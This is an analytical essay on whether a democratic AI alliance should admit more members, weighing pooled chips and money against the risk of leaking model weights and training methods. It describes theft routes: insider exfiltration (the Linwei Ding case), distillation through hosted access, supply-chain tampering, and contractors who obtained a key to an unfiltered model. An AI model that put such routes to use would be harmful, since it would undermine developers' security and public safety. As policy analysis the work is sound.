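# Coalition breadth and leak risk in proposals for a democratic AI alliance

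## What an AI alliance would share, and what could leak from it

Several proposals would have democratic states jointly develop or control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. They differ over how many states to include. An ally can contribute money, electricity, computer chips, researchers and some legitimacy. But the technology may also leak to a rival through people in the allied country who disclose secrets, spies who enter its facilities, or problems within its government.

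Suppose the United States runs such a project with eight allies, and a ninth country asks to join. The country has spare power for data centres and a company that makes equipment chip factories need. It wants its scientists and intelligence service to work with the project's best model. Whether the United States should agree depends a good deal on what the country would get, which the word "member" doesn't specify.

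Proponents of these alliances want a preponderance, an advantage so large that rivals do not expect to win a contest. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for its use. It says AI could do the surveillance and enforcement that authoritarian governments have so far needed people to do, and that a new capability could reach the battlefield within weeks. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies on both sides to skip safety testing, while a lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time for care and give democracies more influence in talks with Beijing. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* proposes pursuing a similar aim, "democratic advantage", through three circles of international cooperation.

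In this debate, the "lead" means the time a rival would need to match the coalition's best model without the help of a leak. That lead is short at present. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones.

### What a thief gains

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best of its time. Its weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having trained it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part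 of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model on and its architecture, meaning its structure before training, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Theft of model weights could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). That estimate fits the lead proponents hope for better than the current lead. If China is six months behind, stealing a model's weights would save it about six months on that model.

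Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also includes methods for running models cheaply in its definition. Such methods let a developer do more with the same chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power a language model needed for a given performance by half about every eight months. A thief who steals a method must still train a model before having anything to run, but can apply the method to every model trained afterwards, given the necessary chips, data and engineers.

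Whether it is worse to lose model weights or algorithms depends on who steals them. A small group that cannot train a large model gains far more from weights. But Anthropic describes China's laboratories as having world-class talent and too few chips, and a method that saves chips is attractive to laboratories in that position. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a firm that made up for scarce computing power partly through better algorithms. Such algorithms are worth stealing even for a laboratory with a modest stock of chips, although, as Anthropic points out, they multiply computing power and cannot replace it.

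Weights and methods also leak in different ways. Weights take up terabytes, so a cap on the data that can leave a building offers some protection. A method may be short enough to explain in a few sentences, and participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which present language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

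With hosted access, people use a model over a network while the weights stay with the developer. Someone who steals a login can use the model until the operator closes the account, and keeps any answers already received but does not get a copy of the model.

A leak is any transfer of model weights or algorithmic secrets to a state or group outside the coalition, whether through espionage, hacking, a disloyal insider or carelessness. The attack surface is all the people, sites, networks and suppliers through which a leak could happen.

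### How well developers guard their models

The usual scale for weight security comes from the same 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights. It has five levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
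| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (the claim need only be plausible) |

An alliance against China has to consider the last two rows. In 2024 RAND wrote that no one could yet achieve SL5, and statements by developers and outside experts in 2025 and 2026 suggest that companies were still well short of it.

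*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3, as covering criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, but state programmes only where they use broad, non-targeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, keeps the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft but adds that the company cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. By then Anthropic had built prototypes of air-gapped workplaces, which have no connection to outside networks, but without matching physical security. Isolated systems for running its models were still a plan. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now treats SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry.

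Outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, gave a lower personal estimate, since the companies do not publish their levels. He or she thought most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. IAPS's *After Mythos* gives no number but considers most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states. As late as August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls with which a developer could reach SL3 in six to 12 months. None of these sources is an audit, but none puts a company at SL5.

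However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is little reassurance, because many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Four things that "membership" may mean

The ninth ally could be applying for access to chips and their supply chain, hosted models, test results, or model weights and methods. The risk of a leak differs enormously between these.

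If a country joins only the supply chain, its company sells equipment to the coalition's chip factories and its government blocks sales of the same equipment to China. Companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands already work alongside American ones in this way, according to Anthropic's paper. This doesn't require giving them access to a model. Chips can still leak, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Such servers help a rival train its own models, but diverting them doesn't expose weights or algorithmic secrets. A subtler danger is that someone could tamper with a part, since RAND lists attacks through suppliers among the ways to steal weights. Excluding the country from the alliance wouldn't reduce that danger if the project kept buying its machines.

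An alliance could also share test results. Members would learn what a new model can do, such as how well it finds flaws in software, and could prepare their defences. The United States already has a roughly similar arrangement at home. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* describes a June 2026 order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An alliance could pass on the findings of such tests without sharing the model. Little would leak, although outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from benchmark results, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

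Hosted access gives an ally most of the practical use of a model, and it is the form of sharing that Washington restricted for its allies in 2026. Companies have run vetted programmes of this kind since April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The weights are not handed over, but capability can leak through distillation, in which a rival asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that proven technology is already enough to build SL5 facilities for running finished models. Such facilities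 would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which might be acceptable for an allied intelligence service but would hardly suit general use across an allied economy.

The last things an alliance could share are weights and methods. An ally with its own copy of the weights can run and alter the model as it likes, and the US government cannot switch it off. This is the fullest kind of membership and by far the most dangerous, because a leaked copy cannot be recovered. The project could also share methods without handing over weights, by keeping the weights in one secure American facility while the ally's researchers help train the next model. Those researchers would still go home knowing how the model works.

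A country's application to join can lead from one kind of sharing to another without anyone deciding that it should. The ninth ally's spare electricity looks like a contribution to the supply chain, but if the project builds a data centre there and runs the model in it, a copy of the weights will be stored in that country.

### How a member enlarges the attack surface

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people could safely have access to weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, the United States and nine allies would reach that limit with three people each. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory requires no direct access to the full weights, which eases the problem somewhat. But restricting access to weights does not protect methods, which researchers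 must know to do their jobs, and every additional employee or contractor raises the risk that methods will leak.

A jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*, he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he was building companies in China. An alliance would have to screen for people like him in every member state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether private companies can screen employees well enough even in one country.

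An alliance may also add facilities. Under that draft standard, which is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, a project may spread over several sites, but every site must meet all the requirements, from entrance traps that stop an intruder following an employee inside to shielding against stray electronic signals. Each enclave that holds weights must sit inside a single facility. The drafters are unsure whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand a state's attack, even with several encryption devices in a row. A site abroad therefore adds a building, its staff and a cable to secure. If it holds a second copy of the weights under weaker protection, the first site's security hardly matters, because a thief will target the second. For this reason, RAND advised developers to gather all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems.

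The government also keeps files on its own networks, including files on the people it has cleared. In 2015 a breach of the American government's personnel office exposed the security clearance records of more than 20 million federal employees. The Cipher Brief article describes these records as raw material for foreign recruiters. A similar list could leak from an ally's ministry even if no intruder reached the model.

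Voters may also replace the government that signed the agreement with one that wants better relations with Beijing. The ninth country's government could use its police to take weights from a data centre there. RAND's security levels help little against this, because most of its analysis is of theft by a foreign state acting in secret. Nevo and colleagues do warn that weights will be much harder for an organisation to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operations on their own soil.

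### Theft and misuse

Public debate often conflates theft with misuse. Theft gives someone else a copy of the model or the knowledge of how to make one. Misuse is harmful use of a model that stays with its operator, through access the operator has granted or failed to block. RAND's security levels cover theft but not the misuse of legitimate interfaces. Anthropic likewise has a security standard against the theft of weights and a separate deployment standard against misuse.

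In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its hosted models, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was accessible this way for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any weights. The incident was a serious failure of control, but not a leak in the sense used here.

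Hostile states can also misuse a model without stealing it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers abuse of its hosted models between December 2025 and August 2026, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic says it detected these operations and shut them down, which it could do because the models ran on systems it controlled. Users who run a copy on their own machines can strip out the safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for models with published weights, and no one can cut off their access.

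For the ninth ally, logins and weights therefore call for different precautions. If careless officials have logins, the main risk is misuse, and the operator can monitor their queries and cut them off. If their ministry holds the weights, the operator can do neither, and a rival could steal them. Distillation shares features of both misuse and theft, since a rival uses hosted access to obtain part of what it would gain by stealing the weights. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and an ally's account would work as well as any other.

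## The case for admitting many allies

Supporters of a broad alliance would probably keep seeking new members. The best-known version of their case comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and feared that it would help authoritarian governments with propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies need the upper hand when very powerful AI arrives.

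He called his plan an "entente strategy", after the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build more powerful models quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment away from adversaries. It would then use its advantage, "even just a temporary one", to achieve military superiority (the stick) and to offer a share in the benefits of AI (the carrot) to "a wider and wider group of countries" in return for their support. Every country that accepts leaves the remaining adversaries more isolated, until they too are better off giving up the contest. The plan depends on many countries joining, because a bargain among two or three could not isolate anyone.

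### What Amodei's coalition would share

In the 2024 essay, countries that back the coalition receive the benefits of AI, such as better medicine and faster growth. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* covered on 26 January 2026, adds military uses. Amodei wants the defence and intelligence services of the United States and its democratic allies to have AI, and thinks a coalition with "predominance" could both defend itself and contain autocracies. But he ranks democracies with strong AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might abuse AI to seize power, because AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get round the usual safeguards.

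By June 2026 the list of proposed commitments was much longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that members freely share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their rules for testing dangerous models, help one another approve medicines developed with AI, defend each other, and renounce AI-powered repression. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally the whole world. To explain the urgency, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

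Members don't share model weights or training methods in any of the three versions. Amodei's coalition is mostly a supply-chain alliance that also gives members hosted access to models, so a careless member could lose chips or logins but not the model. Mutual defence may be an exception, because his list for it includes classified computing for AI. An ally that ran a model on its own classified computers would need a copy of the weights there, but Amodei doesn't say where those computers would be.

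*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), an earlier proposal, has a similar structure. States would regulate their own most capable AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop outsiders from undercutting both commitments, chiefly by controlling chip exports. Most states willing to do all this could join, and O'Keefe left open whether they had to be democracies. He also warned against sharing chips and weights carelessly, because a member that had received them might leave the agreement and keep them.

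### Two plans for building AI together

Amodei's coalition would coordinate what states do about AI and leave companies to build the models. In two other proposals, allies would build the most capable models together, which would put much more at risk.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls his version a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Its members could include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They would pay for a very large cluster of chips and train frontier models on it. Belfield ranks this project, a private one and one run by a single government from 1 (best) to 3 on seven criteria.

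| Criterion | What it means | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the project as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Its protection can stop theft by people who might misuse the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It releases nothing until rigorous tests show that the system is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids a race in which developers take shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
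| Peaceful | It is unlikely to provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its operator is unlikely to turn AI against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a sufficient chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgement, and he acknowledges that the field has no consensus on them. They also don't show how far apart the options are, so an allied project ranked second on security might be almost as secure as a national one or far less secure. Still, Belfield expects the United States to guard a model better alone, even though he advocates including allies.

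Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten rivals less because Washington could hardly plan a surprise attack if it had to persuade several governments and companies to take part in secret. That seems right. His claim about legitimacy is weaker because it rests on several democratically accountable governments taking part, yet he expects the United States to make the decisions and merely notify or consult the others. The allies could bargain before joining, complain afterwards and leave if they were unhappy, but they would have no vote.

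Belfield proposes guarding against theft by putting the clusters in the United States, where American security agencies would control the buildings and networks and vet the staff. He compares the arrangement to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Under this plan, a ninth ally would add people whom attackers could target, but would not add any buildings that hold the model weights.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes sharing more control, on the model of Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Forethought defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal is an unfinished research note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

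"Intelsat for AGI" proposes nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry cannot easily do without. Taiwan could join only later, because making it a founder might put off China, which the project would also invite. Countries that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to models and a share of the profits. Those that refused to stop would lose all trade related to AI.

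The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Members would vote in proportion to their ownership, except companies, which would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

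The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' agreement. This matters because if only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and could release the weights over the objections of all eight allies.

Forethought would also place half of the project's computing power outside the United States, with split weights and kill switches to guard against an American takeover. Belfield rejects a cluster spread over several countries, partly because it would be harder to secure. They disagree because Belfield's arrangements are meant to protect the model from foreign spies, while Forethought's are also meant to protect the allies from the US government.

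### Would there be fewer projects to steal from?

Admitting an ally adds people and perhaps buildings to a project, but it could also remove a target elsewhere if the ally agrees to give up its own project. Under Forethought's proposal, members would stop training frontier models outside the joint project, and the draft treaty would require them to get the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 calculations. A thief who can choose among several developers will pick the one with the weakest defences, whereas a single project could put all its security effort into one set of defences. Forethought mentions easier protection of the weights as one benefit of a monopoly. Belfield likewise wants to merge the remaining private and national projects into his partnership once it has proved itself.

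When O'Keefe wrote in 2024, the four leading developers he named were all American companies. The United States could merge them without any allies, which would remove most of the targets for theft. An ally's promise to give up its own projects therefore matters mainly for projects that don't exist yet. It could matter a good deal if Europe, Japan and Canada would otherwise build a rival model with weaker protection. But if that model were well behind the best one, stealing it would do little for a Chinese laboratory that already had something as good.

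The claim that breadth means fewer targets is a good argument for merging projects but only a modest one for admitting allies. Forethought's comparison supports this. Forethought says an international project could be more secure than competing private companies because governments would help protect it. But the project would have more actors than one run by the United States alone, which Forethought counts as a drawback for security. Belfield ranks the options in the same order.

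Forethought also argues that countries outside the project should gain from it, so that they have less reason to steal the weights or start a race. This might well work for a middle-sized country that mainly wants cheap access. China is a harder case, since it would have to stop training frontier models and rely on a project in which the United States held most of the votes. A government that feared losing access later would still want its own copy of the weights.

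### What the allies would bring

The case for breadth relies heavily on pooled resources, but allies would add little computing power. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Adding all of the EU's capacity to America's would increase the American total by a fifteenth and raise its advantage over China from 5:1 to about 5.3:1. By their count for October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China had 231,000. The other G7 countries together had 79,000, which would add about 7 per cent to the American total.

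If better algorithms keep halving the computing power a model needs every eight months, an extra fifteenth of computing power is worth roughly three weeks of progress. A rival that stole a single method good enough to halve its own needs would gain eight months. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that one serious leak could reduce the coalition's lead by far more than Europe's chips had added to it.

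These shares are a year old, and Europe is building more capacity. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip matched an H100, the five sites would equal nearly half of the American stock of October 2025. The American stock is growing too. Abecassis and colleagues value the European commitments at over €20 billion and report that American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

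The allies' money is a stronger argument for admitting them if costs keep rising. Forethought warns that on present trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The founders would invest in proportion to their ownership, so the eight allies would contribute about $150 billion, a sum that would help even the United States. The argument from electricity is more doubtful. Belfield estimates that a frontier cluster in 2030 could need five gigawatts, and he names Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with cheap power to spare. But Forethought thinks power is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States than in other likely founding countries. And if the cluster is built in the United States for security, it couldn't use an ally's spare electricity, except perhaps Canada's.

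The allies' position in the chip industry is far stronger. O'Keefe reported in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's value. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips. Japan, South Korea and Germany supplied important equipment and materials. No American project could quickly replace these suppliers.

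The alliance could secure its chips through a trade agreement with these countries, without making them members. Their companies already supply American ones without any say over a frontier model. Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group but still relies on TSMC to expand production and give the project's suppliers priority.

The better reason to offer membership is that the suppliers might demand it. Forethought lists threats they could make, including withholding machines from the United States and selling them to China. Belfield adds that excluded allies might combine their chips, researchers and electricity in a project of their own, but he doubts that this threat is very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Forethought thinks governments would weigh this differently if they believed AGI was near, since exclusion would then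 seem to leave them permanently powerless. In that case, the Netherlands might ask for much more than a contract. Washington could offer it votes, profits and hosted access without handing over the weights.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from countries other than the United States and China or work in one. They use this figure to argue for a project without the United States, because the project's members could "call home" their researchers. But the count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, some of them from countries that would not be in any alliance. It also doesn't measure how many of these researchers would refuse to work on a purely American project. Forethought suspects that some would if they thought their work would leave the United States wholly dominant, which is plausible but a guess.

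Admitting allies may also help an AI project keep foreign researchers. Belfield notes that many government facilities require employees to be citizens, sometimes by birth. A national project that adopted such rules could lose foreign researchers whom American companies already employ. An alliance could agree to vet and clear those from member countries. These researchers already know the methods, so keeping them would add less leak risk than hiring new people abroad.

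The evidence on legitimacy is the thinnest. Belfield gives his judgement, and Forethought concedes that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Forethought's separate argument about power is better. It argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because leaders of democracies who want to become dictators are fairly unusual and countries that fear domination by a partner will insist on checks before they join. This matters to anyone who shares Amodei's worry about abuse by democracies. But the argument works only if the allies can block decisions, which they could not do in Belfield's partnership, or under Forethought's draft treaty if the United States held 78 per cent of the votes.

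### Is a bloc of democracies safe, and for whom?

The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the entente in the month Amodei proposed it, calling it a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars*. He argues that if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly try as well, and both will neglect safety. Unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose whichever laboratory finished first, because people will probably learn to build AGI before they learn to control it. He wants countries to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, use AI tools they can control, and hold back AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees.

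A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the dispute depends on how likely two outcomes are: people losing control of AI, and an authoritarian government using it to stay in power indefinitely. Someone who thinks the first is much more likely will side with Tegmark. Amodei takes both dangers seriously but thinks democracies can reduce the second only by staying ahead. The usual reply to Tegmark is that a coalition with a large lead can slow down without losing it. Forethought, for example, wants a monopoly partly so that developers could pause for a few months at a critical moment. Amodei's 2026 proposal also addresses part of Tegmark's objection by combining the coalition with mandatory outside tests and government power to block dangerous models.

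Allies strengthen this reply less than its supporters suggest. Extra European chips worth three weeks of progress would not make up for a pause of several months, and the coalition's rules would not bind China. More money or stricter export controls might lengthen the lead, but allies can apply the controls without joining a project. Tegmark's objection is to racing and applies equally to an American project with no allies, so it has little bearing on whether to admit the ninth country.

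Jordan Ryan (2026) focuses on legitimacy in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a response to Amodei's June essay. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition, so Ryan wants rules that reach everyone. He wants inspectors to have access wherever the dangers arise, including in rival states, and he wants the countries that have to obey the rules to help write them. He points out that the nuclear age produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which included rivals as well as friends. Amodei's plan, by contrast, includes developing countries only as recipients of benefits. Ryan would start a process on verification in the UN General Assembly and give authority over the most dangerous systems to a body broader than any one coalition.

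Amodei could answer that his coalition is open and would ideally include everyone. This only partly answers the complaint, because latecomers would join under rules that others had written. O'Keefe answers it better by asking that poorer states take part from the beginning and lead the drafting of the commitments on sharing benefits. Forethought argues that a UN-led project would be less feasible, would require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and could stall in the Security Council. Ryan admits that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States abandoned talks on biological weapons inspections after a decade of negotiation. Ryan takes the difficulty as a reason to start early.

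Both sides could get much of what they want, because Ryan proposes broad participation in rules and inspections without requiring anyone to share model weights. A UN body could set standards and receive test results while a few states, or only one, kept the models. Inspections would need more care than sharing test results, because an inspector who saw enough of a laboratory to certify its model might also learn how the laboratory trained it.

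## The case for keeping the circle small

A reader of Forethought's research on Intelsat objected that it would be hard, and perhaps impossible, for a project with many member countries to stop the technology from spreading. The reader thought this problem alone could rule out such a project, even if several arguments for it were strong. Someone who accepts the objection will want the United States to build the most capable models alone, or with very few partners.

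Forethought's researchers agreed that the problem was important and suggested several ways to reduce it. The project could limit its membership and demand strong security from the companies it hired. Member governments could forbid frontier development without such security and help protect the developers in their countries. The project could also give each founder only an encrypted piece of the weights, which no founder could use alone, whereas the original Intelsat shared all its technical information. And countries that joined would have less reason to build frontier models of their own, which they might then publish.

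These measures are sensible, but proposing the first means accepting much of the objection. If limiting membership makes a leak less likely, a project with three members should be safer than one with nine. Belfield likewise expects a national project to be more secure than an allied one. Encrypted pieces do not protect the training methods. A security requirement has little effect unless somebody can inspect members' facilities and expel members that fail.

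Forethought's researchers also replied that some diffusion might be good because it would stop power from concentrating in a few hands. That is a reason to share the technology deliberately, but a leak is a poor way to spread power because the technology goes to whichever state has the best spies. Someone who wants allies to have more power can give them votes or hosted access.

### Why one more member might be one too many

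The argument for a small coalition starts from the fact that nobody can recall a copied file. If an ally misses a payment or lets a shipment of chips slip through to China, the other members can make up much of the loss. If it leaks the model weights, they can only train a better model and hope to keep that one safe. In most alliances a strong member can compensate for a weak one, but here one member's failure can expose the weights even if the other eight guard their copies perfectly.

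A single theft need not end the coalition's lead, because the stolen model becomes outdated, but an undetected spy can steal the next model as well.

The United States also has powers over people at home that it lacks abroad. According to AI Frontiers, investigators vetting an employee search criminal and financial records, may interview relatives and acquaintances, and sometimes use a polygraph. If the employee came from the ninth country, many of those records and relatives would be there, and American investigators would depend on that country's agencies to reach them.

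Monitoring would be just as hard to ensure. After Edward Snowden leaked files from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behaviour and carried out independent audits to find rule breaches. The US government can order these measures in its own facilities, but it could only ask an allied ministry to adopt them, and would then have to send inspectors or rely on the ministry's assurances.

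Prosecution is even harder across borders. In July 2026 the US Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three of its subsidiaries. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that the charges were dropped with prejudice, which means the department cannot bring them again. An ally would probably be more helpful than China and might extradite a suspect, but its own courts and ministers would make that decision, and they might hesitate if the suspect was one of their officials.

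A government also has more power over its own companies than over foreign ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act might let the president control who gets computing power and compel American companies to accept defence contracts. Together, these powers could amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Whether this would work is disputed, but the president has no such power over a laboratory in Tokyo or Paris, apart from denying it American chips.

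These limits depend on territory more than on nationality. A Dutch researcher working in a guarded American building is subject to American monitoring and courts while there. The argument is therefore much stronger against a second site abroad than against foreign staff at the American one.

An ally's government may also change, and the new ministers would inherit whatever the old ones had received. American governments change too, which is one reason allies want a share of control. But a new president would not put the weights under another state's authority.

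Finally, common standards may settle at the level the weakest member can meet. If a treaty needs nine signatures, negotiators will be tempted to write security rules that all nine can already meet. This is most likely if the members have equal power. If the United States held most of the votes, it could write the standard itself and keep the weights out of any country that fell short. Even then, it might make an exception for a country whose chip-making machines it needed.

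Two well-known American texts argue that the United States should lead the development of superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at all tasks. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI call for a government-backed project to build it and insist that it be "built by, secured in, and controlled from America". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", from *Situational Awareness*, that only American leadership offers a realistic path to an agreement against the spread of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't require excluding anyone, because the United States could lead a project that included allies.

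### How well the United States vets its own people

The argument from jurisdiction assumes that the United States uses its powers at home well. The record is mixed.

At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people, and the FBI checked each person's background. AI Frontiers expects screening for an AI project to be even more intensive, and a standard government check can already take months or years. It also reports that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Investigators might never complete checks on a large fraction of the people such a project would want to hire.

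The figure comes from a chart by MacroPolo, a think tank, which covers roughly the top 20 per cent of researchers and sorts them by where they took their undergraduate degree. AI Frontiers published the chart in 2025 without saying which year the data describe. A degree from Beijing doesn't establish a person's citizenship, let alone their loyalties. The chart also seems to count researchers wherever they now work, including those in China who would never apply to an American project, so the share among likely applicants is probably lower.

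The circle is unlikely to be small. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. A national project could turn these people away, wait for their clearances or accept less certainty about whether they are a security risk. If it turned them away, it would need researchers from allied countries even more. It could also lose researchers over living conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota.

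Employees have already stolen secrets from American companies. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. The department does not list model weights among the stolen material, but the files would have helped a rival train its own models.

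While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card while he was in China to make it seem that he was at the office. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, about 22 months after the copying began.

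In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out, at least for now, Ding's seven espionage convictions. Reuters (2026) reports in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government. The seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, which was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

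The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese firms. Beijing objected and denied that stolen secrets had contributed to China's progress in AI.

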